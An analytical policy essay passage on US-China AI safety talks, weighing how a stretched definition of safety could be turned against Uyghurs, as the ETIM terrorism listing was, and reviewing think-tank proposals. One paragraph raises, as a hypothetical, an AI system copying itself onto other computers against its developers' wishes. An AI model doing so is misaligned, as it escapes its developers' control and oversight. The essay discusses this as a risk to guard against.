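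Ignoring the warning could also be a mistake, because the accusation could easily be true if the accused group were the Turkistan Islamic Party, which had thousands of armed men in Syria. Washington can check the code but not the accusation, so it would do best to act on the code at once and take longer to act against the group.

### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with counterterrorism is weakest for loss of control, the danger that most worries many AI researchers. If an AI system copies itself onto other computers against its developers' wishes, there is no minority to blame. The word "control" could still be misused, because Chinese policy has demanded "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2017, and the Party might consider a chatbot that criticised it to be out of control. But an agreement to prevent self-copying would be hard to use to justify arrests.

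China does not need an AI safety agreement to censor the internet or surveil Uyghurs. It did not need the ETIM listing to repress them either, since Chinese courts were already sentencing Uyghurs at mass rallies in the 1990s. The listing mainly gave Beijing cover abroad, and an AI agreement might do the same.

The legal effects differ much more. The 2002 listings froze assets, and the UN listing binds every member state. The two governments have so far published no binding rules from their AI dialogue, so no third country could claim that the dialogue required it to deport someone.

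China is also much stronger than it was in 2002 and has its own new AI governance organisation in Shanghai, so it needs an American endorsement less. This makes the endorsement less dangerous, but refusing to cooperate would also protect fewer people, because Beijing can promote its meaning of AI safety through that organisation whether or not Washington takes part.

### Washington's own security language

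The American government has also changed what it means by AI safety. Under President Biden, the term covered testing, transparency and the protection of civil rights. Ryan and colleagues describe how Trump's order of January 2025 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and how his administration dropped the civil-rights protections and removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. An American official who decides which answers count as ideological bias has some of the same discretion as a Chinese official who decides which answers undermine national unity, though the Chinese official can also keep the model off the market.

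Ryan and colleagues think the crucial difference is intent, because harm in democracies mostly comes from neglect, while harm in China is deliberate. This is broadly fair, but as a general rule it is too generous to democracies. American interrogators at Guantánamo reportedly kept Uyghur prisoners awake deliberately for their Chinese questioners.

Washington also uses security as a reason to limit competition. Xiao cites American restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and proposals for security reviews of Chinese models. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew the one it had released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted its controls on that model but limited the stronger one to approved American users. The order had a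 plausible reason, since the stronger model had found unknown vulnerabilities in software. The other measures may have plausible reasons too, just as there was some evidence against ETIM.

Beijing does the same. After a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba stopped its staff from using it. Researchers are most likely to suffer from such suspicion, and Xiao wants meetings where they can talk without fearing that doing so will make travel harder later. Americans can challenge their government in court and in Congress, which Uyghurs in Xinjiang cannot do. But Parhat spent six years at Guantánamo before judges rejected the evidence against him.

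### Safeguards in the published proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to a short list of technical risks: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They rule out a treaty and even shared norms. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* would allow slightly more, including non-binding guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse. A short technical list is the best protection against a stretched definition because it leaves less room for reinterpretation.

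The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that the United States talk with China and set up crisis channels but sign no binding limits. It cites as warnings the 1922 naval treaty, which Japan left in the 1930s, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. This approach would protect the United States from a partner that cheats, but it would do less for third parties. The ETIM listing was not a treaty, and Beijing could still use it against Uyghurs.

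The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that would ease chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks altogether. This separation matters for the Uyghurs. If the ETIM listing was partly a concession, it was made as part of a wider bargain, and officials who are not bargaining have less reason to make concessions.

Several proposals deal with who should attend talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials together with technical experts, partly because of the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Party's top leaders. The R Street Institute objects to the Treasury leading the American side. Kimmel would also ask companies, scientists and the public for comments beforehand, and human rights groups could then raise the treatment of the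 Uyghurs.

Only ASPI starts with the people a government might harm. In The Strategist, it asks democracies to treat protection from government abuse as part of AI safety, ban undisclosed political censorship, stop buying politically filtered models, and restrict exports of surveillance technology. Beijing would not agree to these measures, so democracies would have to adopt them among themselves.

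Chan and Xiao both want the two countries to cooperate against malicious groups, but neither explains how a government that receives information about misuse should check an accusation or what it should do with the name afterwards. Washington could fill much of this gap without asking Beijing, by acting on technical warnings at once, sending any names to specialists, and recording on every copy that the accusation came from China.
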